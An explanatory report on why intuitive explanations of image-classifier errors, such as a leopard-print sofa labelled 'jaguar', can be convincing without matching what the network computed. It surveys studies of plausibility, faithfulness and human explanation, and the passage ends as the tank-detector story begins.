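# Plausible and correct explanations of image-classifier errors

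## What happens when an image classifier makes an error, and what would explain it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "jaguar" or "studio couch". A misclassification occurs when the classifier's top label differs from the label people take as correct. Such errors are common. CaffeNet, a classifier from the mid-2010s, has a top-label accuracy of 56.7 percent according to its specification page, OpenVINO's *caffenet*, so more than four in ten of its top labels are wrong.

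People usually explain a single error with a shared-feature explanation, which names something visible that the picture has in common with the wrong class. The explanation contains a claim about the picture and a claim about what the classifier did with it. Looking at the picture can check only the first claim, and the second can be false even when the first is true.

### The leopard-print sofa

In a well-known case described in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) gave several classifiers a photograph of a sofa with a spotted big-cat print. The photograph contains no animal, and he did not add noise or otherwise alter it. He suspected that classifiers might tell leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart by coat alone, without using jaws, paws or body shape, and he wanted to test this. Coat could be enough because a jaguar's spots form large rosettes with a small spot inside,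 a leopard's rosettes are smaller, and a cheetah has plain scattered spots.

CaffeNet's output for the sofa was "predicted class: 290". In the standard list of 1,000 classes, given in Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k*, number 290 is jaguar. Leopard is 288, and the closest to a correct answer is 831, "studio couch, day bed". The Caffe software seems to use the same numbering. In Cabatuan's *Caffe Classification*, a tutorial run gives its highest scores for a picture to cats, foxes and similar mammals and predicts class 281, which is "tabby cat" on the list.

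Khurshudov then tried commercial services: Clarifai, Microsoft's and Google's recognition services, and ImageIdentify, which Wolfram (2015) had announced that May in *Wolfram Language Artificial Intelligence*. He rotated the photograph by 90 degrees for ImageIdentify and reported that no service had "beaten" the rotated sofa. Later that year, Fire and Schler (2015) cited the post in *Exploring Online Ad Images Using a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Approach* as showing that many such classifiers classify the sofa as a cat.

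A couch labelled as a cat is a rare kind of mistake. The 2017 paper *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* sorted the errors of several publicly available networks by which classes they confused. It found that more than 98 percent of the errors confused classes within the same large group, either natural objects or artifacts. The couch error crosses from one group to the other, which may be part of why it drew so much attention.

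Khurshudov offered an explanation and called it a guess. Training adjusts a classifier to make few errors on a set of labelled pictures, so it favours any simple rule that achieves this. If a training set held 99 leopards and one sofa, a rule that always returned "leopard" would be wrong only 1 percent of the time. Sofas with this print are rare, black spots otherwise belong mostly to big cats, and differences between spots help to separate one big cat from another. Spots are therefore a cheap and useful cue. The design of the networks makes matters worse, on his account, because they collect small local matches from all over the image without checking how the parts fit together. (This is an early version of the view that such networks go by texture, which later researchers tested by experiment.)

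The guess is reasonable, and many readers accepted it, but the post reports no run with the same sofa in plain fabric and no measurement from inside any of the networks. The guess also doesn't quite fit the result, because if leopard print had caused the error, the output should have been 288. One reader in anglerfish's Hacker News thread *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears* (2015) pointed out that the sofa has a jaguar print by the post's own description of rosettes. That makes the explanation fit the result, but the reader suggested it after everyone knew the output.

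Readers of the thread also questioned what the correct label was. CaffeNet has no "sofa" class, only "studio couch", and a reverse image search suggested that the object was a dog bed, which has no class either. "Jaguar" is wrong either way, but we need a correct label to say how far off the network was. This report uses "studio couch" from here on.

### From pixels to a label

CaffeNet is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small learned filters across an image, layer after layer, and turns the result into class scores. BAIR, the Berkeley laboratory that distributes it, describes it as AlexNet with a minor variation. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained AlexNet on more than a million photographs in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. AlexNet has 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

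The input is a grid of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values for each pixel, or 154,587 numbers. The network receives no other information, such as which pixels belong to the sofa and which to the wall behind it.

The first layer passes filters, which are small blocks of weights, over this grid. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is an activation, the number that a unit inside the network outputs for a given image. Each filter produces a map of activations, with high values wherever the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern. A filter that matched a dark blob on a lighter background would give high values all over both the sofa and a jaguar.

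Later layers work in the same way on the maps from the layer before, so their filters can match combinations of simpler patterns. AlexNet has five convolutional layers. A pooling step follows some of them and keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Pooling makes the maps smaller and discards some information about exactly where a pattern occurred. By the end of the fifth layer, the image has become 256 maps of 6 by 6 values, or 9,216 numbers.

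In each of the next two layers, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer below. These layers reduce the 9,216 numbers to a final feature vector of 4,096 numbers, which contains everything the network will use to choose a label. Such vectors can also serve as general descriptions of pictures. Fire and Schler used a network of this type to turn 261,752 advertising images into vectors of 4,096 numbers, then grouped the advertisements by comparing the vectors.

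The last layer computes a logit for each class, the raw score that the class gets before scores become probabilities. Each class has its own 4,096 weights and one constant. If h1, h2 and so on are the numbers in the final feature vector, then

logit of a class = (weight 1 × h1) + (weight 2 × h2) + … + (weight 4,096 × h4,096) + constant

A function called softmax converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them, so that the probabilities add up to one. The order of the classes does not change, and the class with the highest logit becomes the top label. (Caffe can also run the network on several crops of a picture and combine the results. The steps here are those for a single crop.)

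This kind of network cannot output "none of these" because its probabilities over the 1,000 classes must add up to one. Khurshudov likewise complained that a classifier puts a shape that is not a digit in the closest category even when the likeness is negligible, whereas a person can say that it is not a digit.

### The margin

For any error one can compare two of the logits directly. The margin is the logit of the wrong label minus the logit of the correct label:

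margin = logit of "jaguar" − logit of "studio couch"

The top label is the one with the highest logit. If a classifier labels a studio couch "jaguar", the logit of "jaguar" must exceed the logit of "studio couch", so the margin between them is positive. Explaining the error therefore means explaining why the margin is positive. With softmax, the ratio of the two probabilities equals e raised to the power of the margin, so a margin of 3 makes the wrong label about 20 times as probable as the correct one. Khurshudov printed only the class number for the sofa, so we know that the margin was positive but not how large it was.

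A positive margin can come from a high jaguar logit, a low couch logit, or both. The spots are an obvious candidate for explaining a high jaguar logit. But the photograph may also have been a poor example of a studio couch, with an odd shape or an unusual angle, in which case part of the explanation is what the network failed to detect. People who ask why the network "saw a jaguar" tend to overlook this part.

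The margin can also be split exactly into a sum of terms, since each logit is a weighted sum over the same 4,096 numbers. Each number in the final feature vector contributes its value multiplied by the difference between its jaguar weight and its couch weight, and the difference between the two constants completes the total. Anyone with the model file and the photograph can write out all these terms. They do not yet explain the error, because a large contribution from, say, h2,107 does not show what in the picture made h2,107 large. Every weight was open to inspection when Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, that there was no clear understanding of why such networks perform so well.

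### Two explanations of the same error

The shared-feature explanation of the sofa error is that the network returned "jaguar" because the sofa has spots like a jaguar's. A mechanistic explanation describes which internal computations produced the output and how. For the sofa, this would require identifying the activations that contributed most to the positive margin, tracing them back through the layers to the parts of the image that produced them, and showing that the margin shrinks or changes sign when those activations change.

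If the activations in question turn out to respond to rosettes, the mechanistic explanation confirms the shared-feature explanation and adds detail. The two can also disagree, and the photograph doesn't show whether they do. Suppose that two networks, A and B, both label the sofa "jaguar" with a margin of 3 (the numbers here are invented). In network A, the margin comes mostly from the print, and with plain grey fabric on the same sofa it falls to −2 and the label becomes "studio couch". In network B, the spots have almost no effect on either logit. The margin comes mainly from the curved outline of the cushions and from the background, so with grey fabric it falls only to 2.5 and the label is still "jaguar". A person who looks at the photograph and the label will give the same explanation for both networks, and it will be correct for A but wrong for B.

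The 2015 post doesn't show whether CaffeNet was more like A or B. A may well be more likely, given how distinctive the print is, but the photograph and the label fit both equally well.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms for this difference come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which drew on earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper is about language-processing systems, but the definitions do not depend on the type of input, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) uses them for systems that combine images and text.

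An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an added component, trained on sentences that people wrote, that justifies each decision in a sentence. People will tend to find these sentences convincing, but there is no guarantee that they describe how the system made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider high plausibility with low faithfulness dangerous. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of how the software reached it, may be worse off than a judge who sees no account. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up, adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's answer was correct.

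Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should not be tested by asking people, even experts, whether an explanation is right. People who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's computation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. They also reject tests that compare an explanation with reasons supplied by people. Such tests favor explanations that match human ideas of what the model should do, but an explanation method has to work for wrong answers as well as right ones. The temptation to rely on human ideas is strong in the sofa example, because a person looking for the cause of the error will look for something that could have misled a person.

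An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with what the model computed.

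Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. A readable explanation leaves out most of what happened in a network with 60 million parameters, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect nobody will find a strictly faithful one. They ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, possibly for one kind of input or even a single input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem because researchers have to rely on indirect measures whose conclusions vary across tasks and models.

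### Interventions

Most of these measures involve an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the image or to an activation, made to see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a simple form for text, called erasure. A researcher deletes the words that an explanation ranks as most relevant and expects the decision to change. Deleting the least relevant words should leave the decision the same.

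For the sofa, the obvious intervention is to replace the print with grey fabric in the photograph, keep the outline, lighting and background the same, and run CaffeNet again. Recording the margin is better than recording only the label, because a fall from 3 to 0.5 would show that the print mattered even though the label stayed "jaguar". A researcher can also leave the photograph unchanged and intervene on activations, setting chosen ones to zero partway through the computation and letting the later layers continue from there. This tests a claim about the inside of the network more directly than any edit to the picture can.

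The sofa case includes one rough, unplanned comparison of this kind. ImageIdentify failed on the rotated photograph, but when readers of the Hacker News thread submitted the upright version, one got "a small sofa" and another got a settee. A commenter who wrote as one of the service's developers said they had not trained it to handle arbitrarily large rotations. Both versions show the same spots, so the spots alone cannot explain ImageIdentify's error, though they may have contributed to it. One reader suggested that "sofa" and "leopard" had been almost tied and that the rotation put "leopard" ahead. The comparison does not apply to CaffeNet, which returned "jaguar" for the upright sofa.

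## How do people explain a misclassified image?

Khurshudov and most of his readers attributed the sofa error to something visible in the photograph. In later controlled studies of such explanations, some researchers asked people to predict when a classifier would fail and explain their predictions, and others asked people to alter a misclassified image so that the classifier would label it correctly. In both tasks, people relied mostly on what they saw in the picture and what they knew about the objects in it.

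### Predicting when a classifier will fail

A person who understands why a classifier makes errors should be able to predict some of them. Bos and colleagues tested this in *Mental models of AI-based systems* (2019) by having people predict an image classifier's performance over a series of trials. Their predictions did not improve, and they tended to assume that the classifier worked in some of the ways they thought their own vision did. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) reports these results and a new experiment by some of the same researchers.

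The new experiment had 149 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two thirds of them had no experience with image classifiers. The classifier sorted photographs by whether they were about baseball. Most of the photographs that weren't about baseball showed other sports. A CNN with its last ten layers removed turned each photograph into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then used the vector to classify the photograph.

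Each person saw 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For each one, they decided whether it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer, rated their confidence and could write down a reason. They then learned the classifier's answer. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly 14 in every block. Anyone who could recognise baseball could therefore score 14 out of 20 by always predicting that the classifier would be correct.

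In the second and third blocks, some participants also saw four "neighbours" below each photograph. These were the four pictures closest to it on a two-dimensional map that the researchers made from the classifier's feature vectors. The average scores out of 20 were as follows.

| Block | Photograph only | With neighbours from block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

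People who saw only the photographs never reached an average of 14. They may still have learned something, because someone who predicted errors for six randomly chosen photographs in a block would average only 11.6. But they had not learned enough to make predicting errors worthwhile, even after 40 photographs with feedback and with a $5 bonus offered to the best performers in the last block.

The neighbours raised the average in the last block to 14.3, just above the score for always predicting a correct answer. Participants did better when more of the neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier had chosen. They may simply have treated the neighbours as votes, which would improve their predictions without showing them what the network had detected in any photograph.

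Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. The accuracy of their own labels fell from 98.9 percent in the first block to 92.4 percent in the second and 93.4 percent in the third, while people who saw only the photographs stayed at about 98 percent. Glasgow and colleagues show two photographs that people who saw the neighbours labelled correctly only 73 and 56 percent of the time, against 99 percent for the others. They suggest that people had begun to "mechanomorphize" themselves, meaning they had shifted their own judgement towards the classifier's.

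People who saw only the photographs were slightly more confident in their predictions (4.89 against 4.75 on a seven-point scale) but predicted less accurately.

### The reasons people gave

The participants wrote about 8,000 comments, nearly 100,000 words. This was too much to code in full, so the researchers focused on people who had done especially well or badly. The comments mentioned the sport, the players and the crowd, equipment such as bats and gloves, the field or stadium, the players' poses and how blurry the picture was. Some people simply wrote that a photograph was "clearly baseball". Those who saw neighbours wrote more about the classifier and less about equipment and uniforms.

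Most of these reasons name something visible in the photograph. One participant pointed out that a soccer ball was "much larger than any ball you would typically see" in a picture of baseball. This is a good reason for a person to rule out baseball, but using it to explain the classifier assumes that some of the 4,096 numbers represent the ball as a separate object with a size. The participant had no way to know whether they do.

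Some of the better performers changed their minds as they received feedback. One had expected bats and gloves to matter but came to think the field and uniforms mattered more. The new explanation presumably fitted the feedback better, but it was still a list of visible objects. One of the weaker performers wrote that only "my confusion" had changed during the experiment.

Participants gave their reasons before they learned the classifier's answer, so they were explaining their predictions rather than known errors. Even so, they commented on 70 percent of the trials in which the classifier wrongly answered "baseball", but on only 53 percent of those in which it correctly rejected a photograph. People may have had more to write about in the first set because those photographs shared visible features with baseball, and the classifier may have responded to some of the same features. If so, shared-feature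 explanations would be right for some of these errors, but the experiment did not test this.

### Repairing the image

People can also explain an error by showing how the image would have to differ for the classifier to label it correctly. An image altered so that the classifier answers differently is called a counterfactual.

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to draw counterfactuals of this kind. They trained a CNN to recognise handwritten digits with 98.93 percent accuracy and picked 50 of its 107 errors at random. Forty-two computer science students then edited these digits with an on-screen pen and eraser. They were told how the network had mislabelled each digit, for example a 5 as a 3, and asked to change the image to help the network label it correctly. Half were also told to make the smallest changes possible.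 In a separate pilot study, five people edited 30 doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas that another CNN had mislabelled.

The researchers gave the same errors to four computer methods that search for counterfactuals. One of them, Min-Edit, starts from the original image and looks for a new image that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(probability of the correct class − target probability)² + λ × (total change in pixel values)

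The squared term shrinks as the network's output approaches the target, while the rest grows with every altered pixel. The number λ sets their relative weight. The search therefore tends to end with an image that barely differs from the original and that the network only just assigns to the correct label.

People made much larger changes than the computer methods did, and they usually turned the misclassified drawing into a typical example of the right class. When the network labelled a helicopter "mushroom", people added rotor blades, whereas the computer methods slightly changed a few pixels or, in one case, found no solution. When it labelled an unfinished pizza "mushroom", people finished the pizza. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but they still changed far more than a method like Min-Edit does.

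The repairs generally worked. Delaney and colleagues ran the network many times on each edited image, with different units switched off at random, and averaged its probability for the correct class. The average was 0.94 for digits edited by people and 0.66 for digits edited by the best computer method. For doodles, the averages were 0.71 and 0.34.

These figures come from averaging all the participants' edits to each image, not from individual drawings. Averaging cannot have exaggerated the size of the human changes, because the averaged image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average. But it may have made the results look more typical of the class than any one person's drawing. The doodle results also come from only five people.

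### Why a repair does not show the cause

People who can repair an error have not necessarily understood it. Suppose the network gives the helicopter doodle a logit of 8 for "mushroom" and 6 for "helicopter", so the margin is 2 (these numbers are invented). Someone adds rotor blades, which raise the helicopter logit to 11 and leave the mushroom logit at 8. The margin falls to −3 and the label is now correct.

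The repair worked, but it left the mushroom logit unchanged, and we still don't know which lines in the doodle produced it. It could come from a rounded cabin above a thin stalk, as a person might guess, or equally from the thickness of the strokes or the position of the drawing in the frame.

The repair shows that the network would have labelled the doodle correctly if the doodle had included those blades, so the lack of blades is part of the explanation in a weak sense. But many other changes would have worked too, including some that a person would hardly notice. Almost any well-trained network should correctly label a carefully drawn, typical helicopter, whatever caused the original error. Since we would expect this repair to succeed under nearly every explanation of the error, its success gives us little reason to prefer one.

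Adding blades also puts more ink on the page, makes the drawing wider and introduces a long thin line. To find out which of these changes mattered, a researcher could add the same amount of ink somewhere else, or draw the blades detached from the cabin. To test whether the rounded cabin caused the high mushroom logit, the researcher would have to flatten the cabin, leave the rest of the doodle unchanged and record both logits.

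Similarly, adding large armrests to the photograph of the leopard-print sofa might change the label to "studio couch" without removing any spots. That would correct the label, but it wouldn't show whether the spots had caused the error. The grey-fabric edit is a better test because it changes the suspected cause.

Delaney and colleagues also noticed that people added pixels more often than they erased them, so they tended to supply what the right class was missing and leave in place what supported the wrong class. People who ask why a network "saw a jaguar" tend to focus on what supported the wrong class and overlook what the right class was missing. What people focus on may therefore depend on how the question is asked.

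### Assuming that a classifier sees as people do

Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, proposed cognitive anthropomorphism, the expectation that AI has the same nature as human intelligence, as a general reason why people misjudge classifiers. Nass and colleagues had earlier argued that people treat computers socially, much as they treat other people. Mueller suggested that people also assume computers recognise things much as humans do.

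This assumption fails in several ways. People can usually recognise an object when it is rotated, partly hidden or in an unusual place, and they infer its three-dimensional shape from a flat picture. They can also tell that a blurred form is a person when they cannot make out any details, whereas blur often severely impairs a classifier. When a classifier mislabels a slightly blurred photograph, someone who expected it to cope with the blur will look for a cause in the objects instead.

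The labels can mislead people in a similar way. Mueller notes that the standard list of 1,000 classes includes more than 100 types of dog but has no class for "dog". A classifier trained on this list has to label an unfamiliar dog as a particular breed, so an answer such as "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" can suggest more precision than the system has. A person who named that breed would probably have a reason for not just saying "dog", so someone trying to explain the classifier's answer may search the picture for signs of the breed.

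Mueller's article is a commentary and does not measure how often people make this assumption. He also mentions that Bos and colleagues had a more favourable name for a similar idea, "effective anthropomorphism". In their view, treating a classifier as if it saw like a person can help people form a first idea of how it works. That seems reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about the system, but it becomes a problem when people keep using that first idea to explain particular errors.

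### A model of how people project their beliefs

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) built a mathematical model on a similar idea. They proposed that people start by assuming the AI shares their beliefs, then revise that assumption by comparing the explanation they see with the one they would have given themselves.

The test of the model used 89 photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw each photograph with two labels and chose the one they thought the network had given. One label was always correct, and for the 59 errors the other was the network's answer.

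The 41 people who had no further information chose the correct label in 73 percent of trials, although the network had given it for only 34 percent of the photographs. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of projection, since people find such pictures easy and would expect the network to find them easy too. But people would also choose the correct label if they believed that image classifiers are usually accurate.

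Another 46 people made the same choice while looking at a saliency map, a heat map meant to show which pixels mattered to the output. The model predicts their answers with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

belief in a label after seeing the map ∝ belief in the label before × fit between the map and the label

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The researchers took the belief before seeing the map from the answers of the first group. To measure the fit, they asked other people to mark the part of each photograph that was important for a given label, and calculated how similar the saliency map was to the average of these markings. If s is the similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

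fit = λ × e^(−λ × (1 − s))

Here λ is a number the researchers estimated from the data, unrelated to the λ in Min-Edit. A larger λ means people's belief in a label falls faster as the map departs from what they would have marked.

One of their photographs had the labels "toaster" and "quill". Suppose, with invented numbers, that people are at first 60 percent confident that the network answered "toaster" and 40 percent confident that it answered "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the area that people would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the area they would mark for a quill, and λ is 4. The map then fits "quill" e², or about 7.4, times as well as "toaster". Belief in "quill" rises from 40 to about 83 percent because the map is closer to what people would have highlighted for a quill.

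The model predicted how often people would match the network's answer for each of the 89 photographs, and its ordering of the photographs was very similar to the real one (rank correlation .86). This figure applies to people who had seen saliency maps, and some of the agreement comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers had measured on the same photographs. Adding the comparison with people's own markings improved the predictions modestly over the starting beliefs alone, reducing mean squared error by 0.014.

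The maps helped people identify the network's errors in this study. However, *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) found that similar displays reduced people's accuracy at guessing a classifier's wrong label from 0.73 to 0.63.

The marking task comes close to asking people to explain an error. For the wrong labels, participants had to enclose the regions "you believe the robot attended to". They had no information about the network, so they could only mark the regions that would have suggested the label to them. The researchers excluded people whose markings were far from the average, because attentive participants in their pilot study tended to choose the same regions. If so, people can agree on which part of a picture led to an error without any evidence from the network. Their agreement would then reflect how similar they are to each other and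 would not support the explanation.

### Whether people and classifiers make the same errors

Projecting one's own vision onto a classifier can mislead, because classifiers and people often fail on different pictures or for different reasons. *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks* (Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared people with six popular classifiers on pictures of ten kinds of tool, altered with 17 visual transforms. None of the transforms substantially impaired people's recognition, but almost all of them harmed nearly every classifier, often catastrophically. The mistakes people made were mostly confusions over what a tool was for.

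The researchers also asked people how they expected AI classifiers to perform, and their expectations matched human errors more closely than the classifiers' errors. This is more direct evidence of cognitive anthropomorphism than the 73 percent in the study by Yang and colleagues, because a general belief that classifiers are accurate would not by itself lead people to expect the particular errors that humans make.

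More accurate networks do not necessarily make errors that are more like people's. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2025), Liu, Wei and colleagues trained classifiers with 13 methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The training labels came from human annotators and contained mistakes. The classifiers reached 84.5 to 90.0 percent accuracy, compared with about 82 percent for the annotators. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, but the annotators' mistakes were different from theirs.

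Liu and colleagues also calculated how well one classifier's results matched those of another classifier or a person, on a set of images with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Unrelated results would score 0.5. Pairs of classifiers scored 0.59 or higher, while a classifier and a person scored between 0.46 and 0.49, so knowing which images a classifier got wrong was almost no help in predicting a person's errors. The classifiers still resembled one another more than they resembled people when the researchers trained them on different annotators' labels or used different network designs.

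Some of this difference may come from careless clicks by the annotators, who were crowd workers. An error rate of 18 percent on such ordinary classes probably includes some of these, and they would not resemble any machine's errors. Liu and colleagues caution that their findings might not extend to other sets of images.

However, a study with distorted pictures points to the same conclusion. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that one person's error on a picture predicted another person's response better than it predicted any model's response. The paper concludes that the visual features people use overlap more with those used by other people than with those used by the models. It infers this from patterns of error and does not identify the features that any model used.

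When Liu and colleagues sorted the pictures by how long people took to label them, or by how much people disagreed, both people and machines did worse on the harder ones. When they sorted them by the machines' confidence, the machines' accuracy changed greatly and people's changed very little. So machines usually struggle with pictures that people find hard, but they also struggle with many that people find easy. A person's guess about the cause of an error may be more reliable when the picture is also ambiguous to people. It may be less reliable for the leopard-print sofa, which nobody would have mistaken for a jaguar.

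## Why can a wrong explanation feel right?

People who explain a classifier's error usually already know the wrong label when they start looking for a cause. They can search the picture for something that fits the label, and they will nearly always find it. They then feel that they understand the error, and this feeling depends surprisingly little on whether the explanation is true.

### Finding a feature that fits the label

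Suppose CaffeNet had given the leopard-print sofa a different wrong label. The three labels below are all among its classes, but it returned none of them.

| Wrong label | Explanation |
|---|---|
| honeycomb | The print consists of dark rings packed side by side, like the cells of a honeycomb. |
| French loaf | The sofa is long, rounded and golden brown. |
| sleeping bag | The sofa is a long, padded shape covered in soft fabric. |

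Each explanation takes a few seconds to think of and names something in the picture. If the network had returned "honeycomb", people would probably have talked about repeated rings instead of jaguars.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general argument in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). Any two things have some property in common, so calling them similar tells us almost nothing until we add in what respect. He also showed that if every property counts equally, any two things have exactly as many in common as any other two. To count properties, he treated each one as the class of things that have it. Two given things both belong to a class whenever it contains them and any selection of the remaining things, so

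number of properties that any two of n things share = 2^(n − 2)

A world containing only a jaguar, a leopard-print sofa, a grey sofa and a loaf has 15 possible classes with at least one member. Any two of these things appear together in 4 of those classes. By this count, the leopard-print sofa is as similar to the grey sofa as it is to the jaguar or the loaf.

People compare pictures by the properties that seem important, but Goodman argued that importance changes with the person and the purpose. At an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and a passenger about where it is going. In a misclassified picture, the important properties are the ones that affected the logits, but a person looking at the picture will notice the ones that are important to people, which may be different.

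A finding supports an explanation only if we would be less likely to make that finding when the explanation is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a visible shared feature caused an error. They are certain to find such a feature in the picture if one did cause the error, but they also have a 95 percent chance of finding one if something else did. Finding one should then raise their belief from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

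A close and unusual match deserves more weight. The print looks much more like a jaguar's coat than the sofa looks like a loaf, and few other labels would have fitted the picture so well. But people who hear the label before judging the match may see the picture differently because of it.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, found that people described an ambiguous drawing differently depending on which drawing they saw beside it. They showed 24 students pairs of drawings and asked them to list what the two had in common and how they differed. Most of the pairs included an ambiguous drawing, such as a comb-like shape that had either three or four prongs, depending on whether a bump at one end counted. Some students saw it next to a shape with three clear prongs and others next to a shape with four. Students gave about three times as many descriptions of the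 ambiguous drawing that matched its partner as descriptions that did not (an average of 15.75 against 4.86). The tendency was weaker but still present when they listed differences.

When the drawings were unambiguous, students were more likely to mention features that distinguished one from another. A wrong label should therefore most influence how people see the unclear parts of a picture. Medin and colleagues also mention a 1932 experiment by Carmichael, Hogan and Walter in which people remembered drawings as looking more like the objects named in their labels.

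Medin and colleagues argued that similarity is less empty than Goodman thought, because the process of comparison determines which properties count, and does so in a fairly regular way. If so, people who hear the same wrong label will tend to find the same feature. This may partly explain why attentive participants in Yang and colleagues' study marked the same regions of a picture.

### The feeling of understanding

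Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand the way things work, an effect known as the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants first rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than they had before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

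The sofa explanation has the same weakness. "It has spots like a jaguar's" sounds complete until someone asks for the steps between the spots and the label. Most people who find the explanation satisfying could not give those steps.

Software-generated explanations can create a similar illusion of understanding. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers who were not AI specialists. Participants tried to work out how a model behaved in general from explanations that showed how much each input had contributed to a single prediction. They felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

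People may feel they understand because they have answered an easier question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not hear about radio waves. For a picture misclassified as a jaguar, the easier question is probably "What here could remind a person of a jaguar?"

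People use a similar shortcut to explain their own choices. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings and never mentioned position, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by thinking of what would plausibly cause such a choice. Someone who explains a network's output has even less information, because they did not make the choice themselves.

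The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. He attributed much of this sense to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once we know it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may also be subject to this illusion of understanding, and Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes recent views that they may not differ much from laypeople.

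Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) compared a false explanation with a true one in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. They randomly assigned 149 trainee teachers, most of whom knew little physics, to watch one of two videos about force. The videos had the same design and narrator and were almost the same length. One correctly explained that force changes an object's motion. The other presented the common misconception that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out.

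| After the video | Correct video | False video |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had understood (1 = strongest, 5 = weakest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |
| Score for correct ideas (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Score for mistaken ideas (0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The two groups were about equally sure that they had understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the false video to be more convincing because it fits everyday experience, but the small difference in its favour could easily be due to chance. The students watched the video as part of a university study, which may have led them to trust it. Even so, these learners could not use their feeling of understanding to tell the true explanation from the false one.

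Mistaken beliefs can also survive new information. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied people who made decisions alone, with an AI system's predictions, or with both predictions and an explanation of the features behind them. Laypeople played an investment game, and property experts estimated asking prices for German apartments. The explanations changed how people weighed information and what they believed about the task. But people showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what fits one's existing beliefs, in how they made these changes, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. Someone who already thinks classifiers rely on surface patterns would presumably accept "it was the spots" more readily than "it was the wall behind the sofa".

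Incomplete explanations allow the same bias. Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that people fill the gaps in explanations of language models with their own knowledge of the world. A short explanation of an image error has large gaps, which people can fill with what they know about the things pictured, such as sofas and jaguars.

### The tank detector

One of the best-known explanations of a network's failure may not be about a real network. In the usual story, the US Army trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees. It did well on the photographs set aside for testing but failed on new ones. Someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without. The network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

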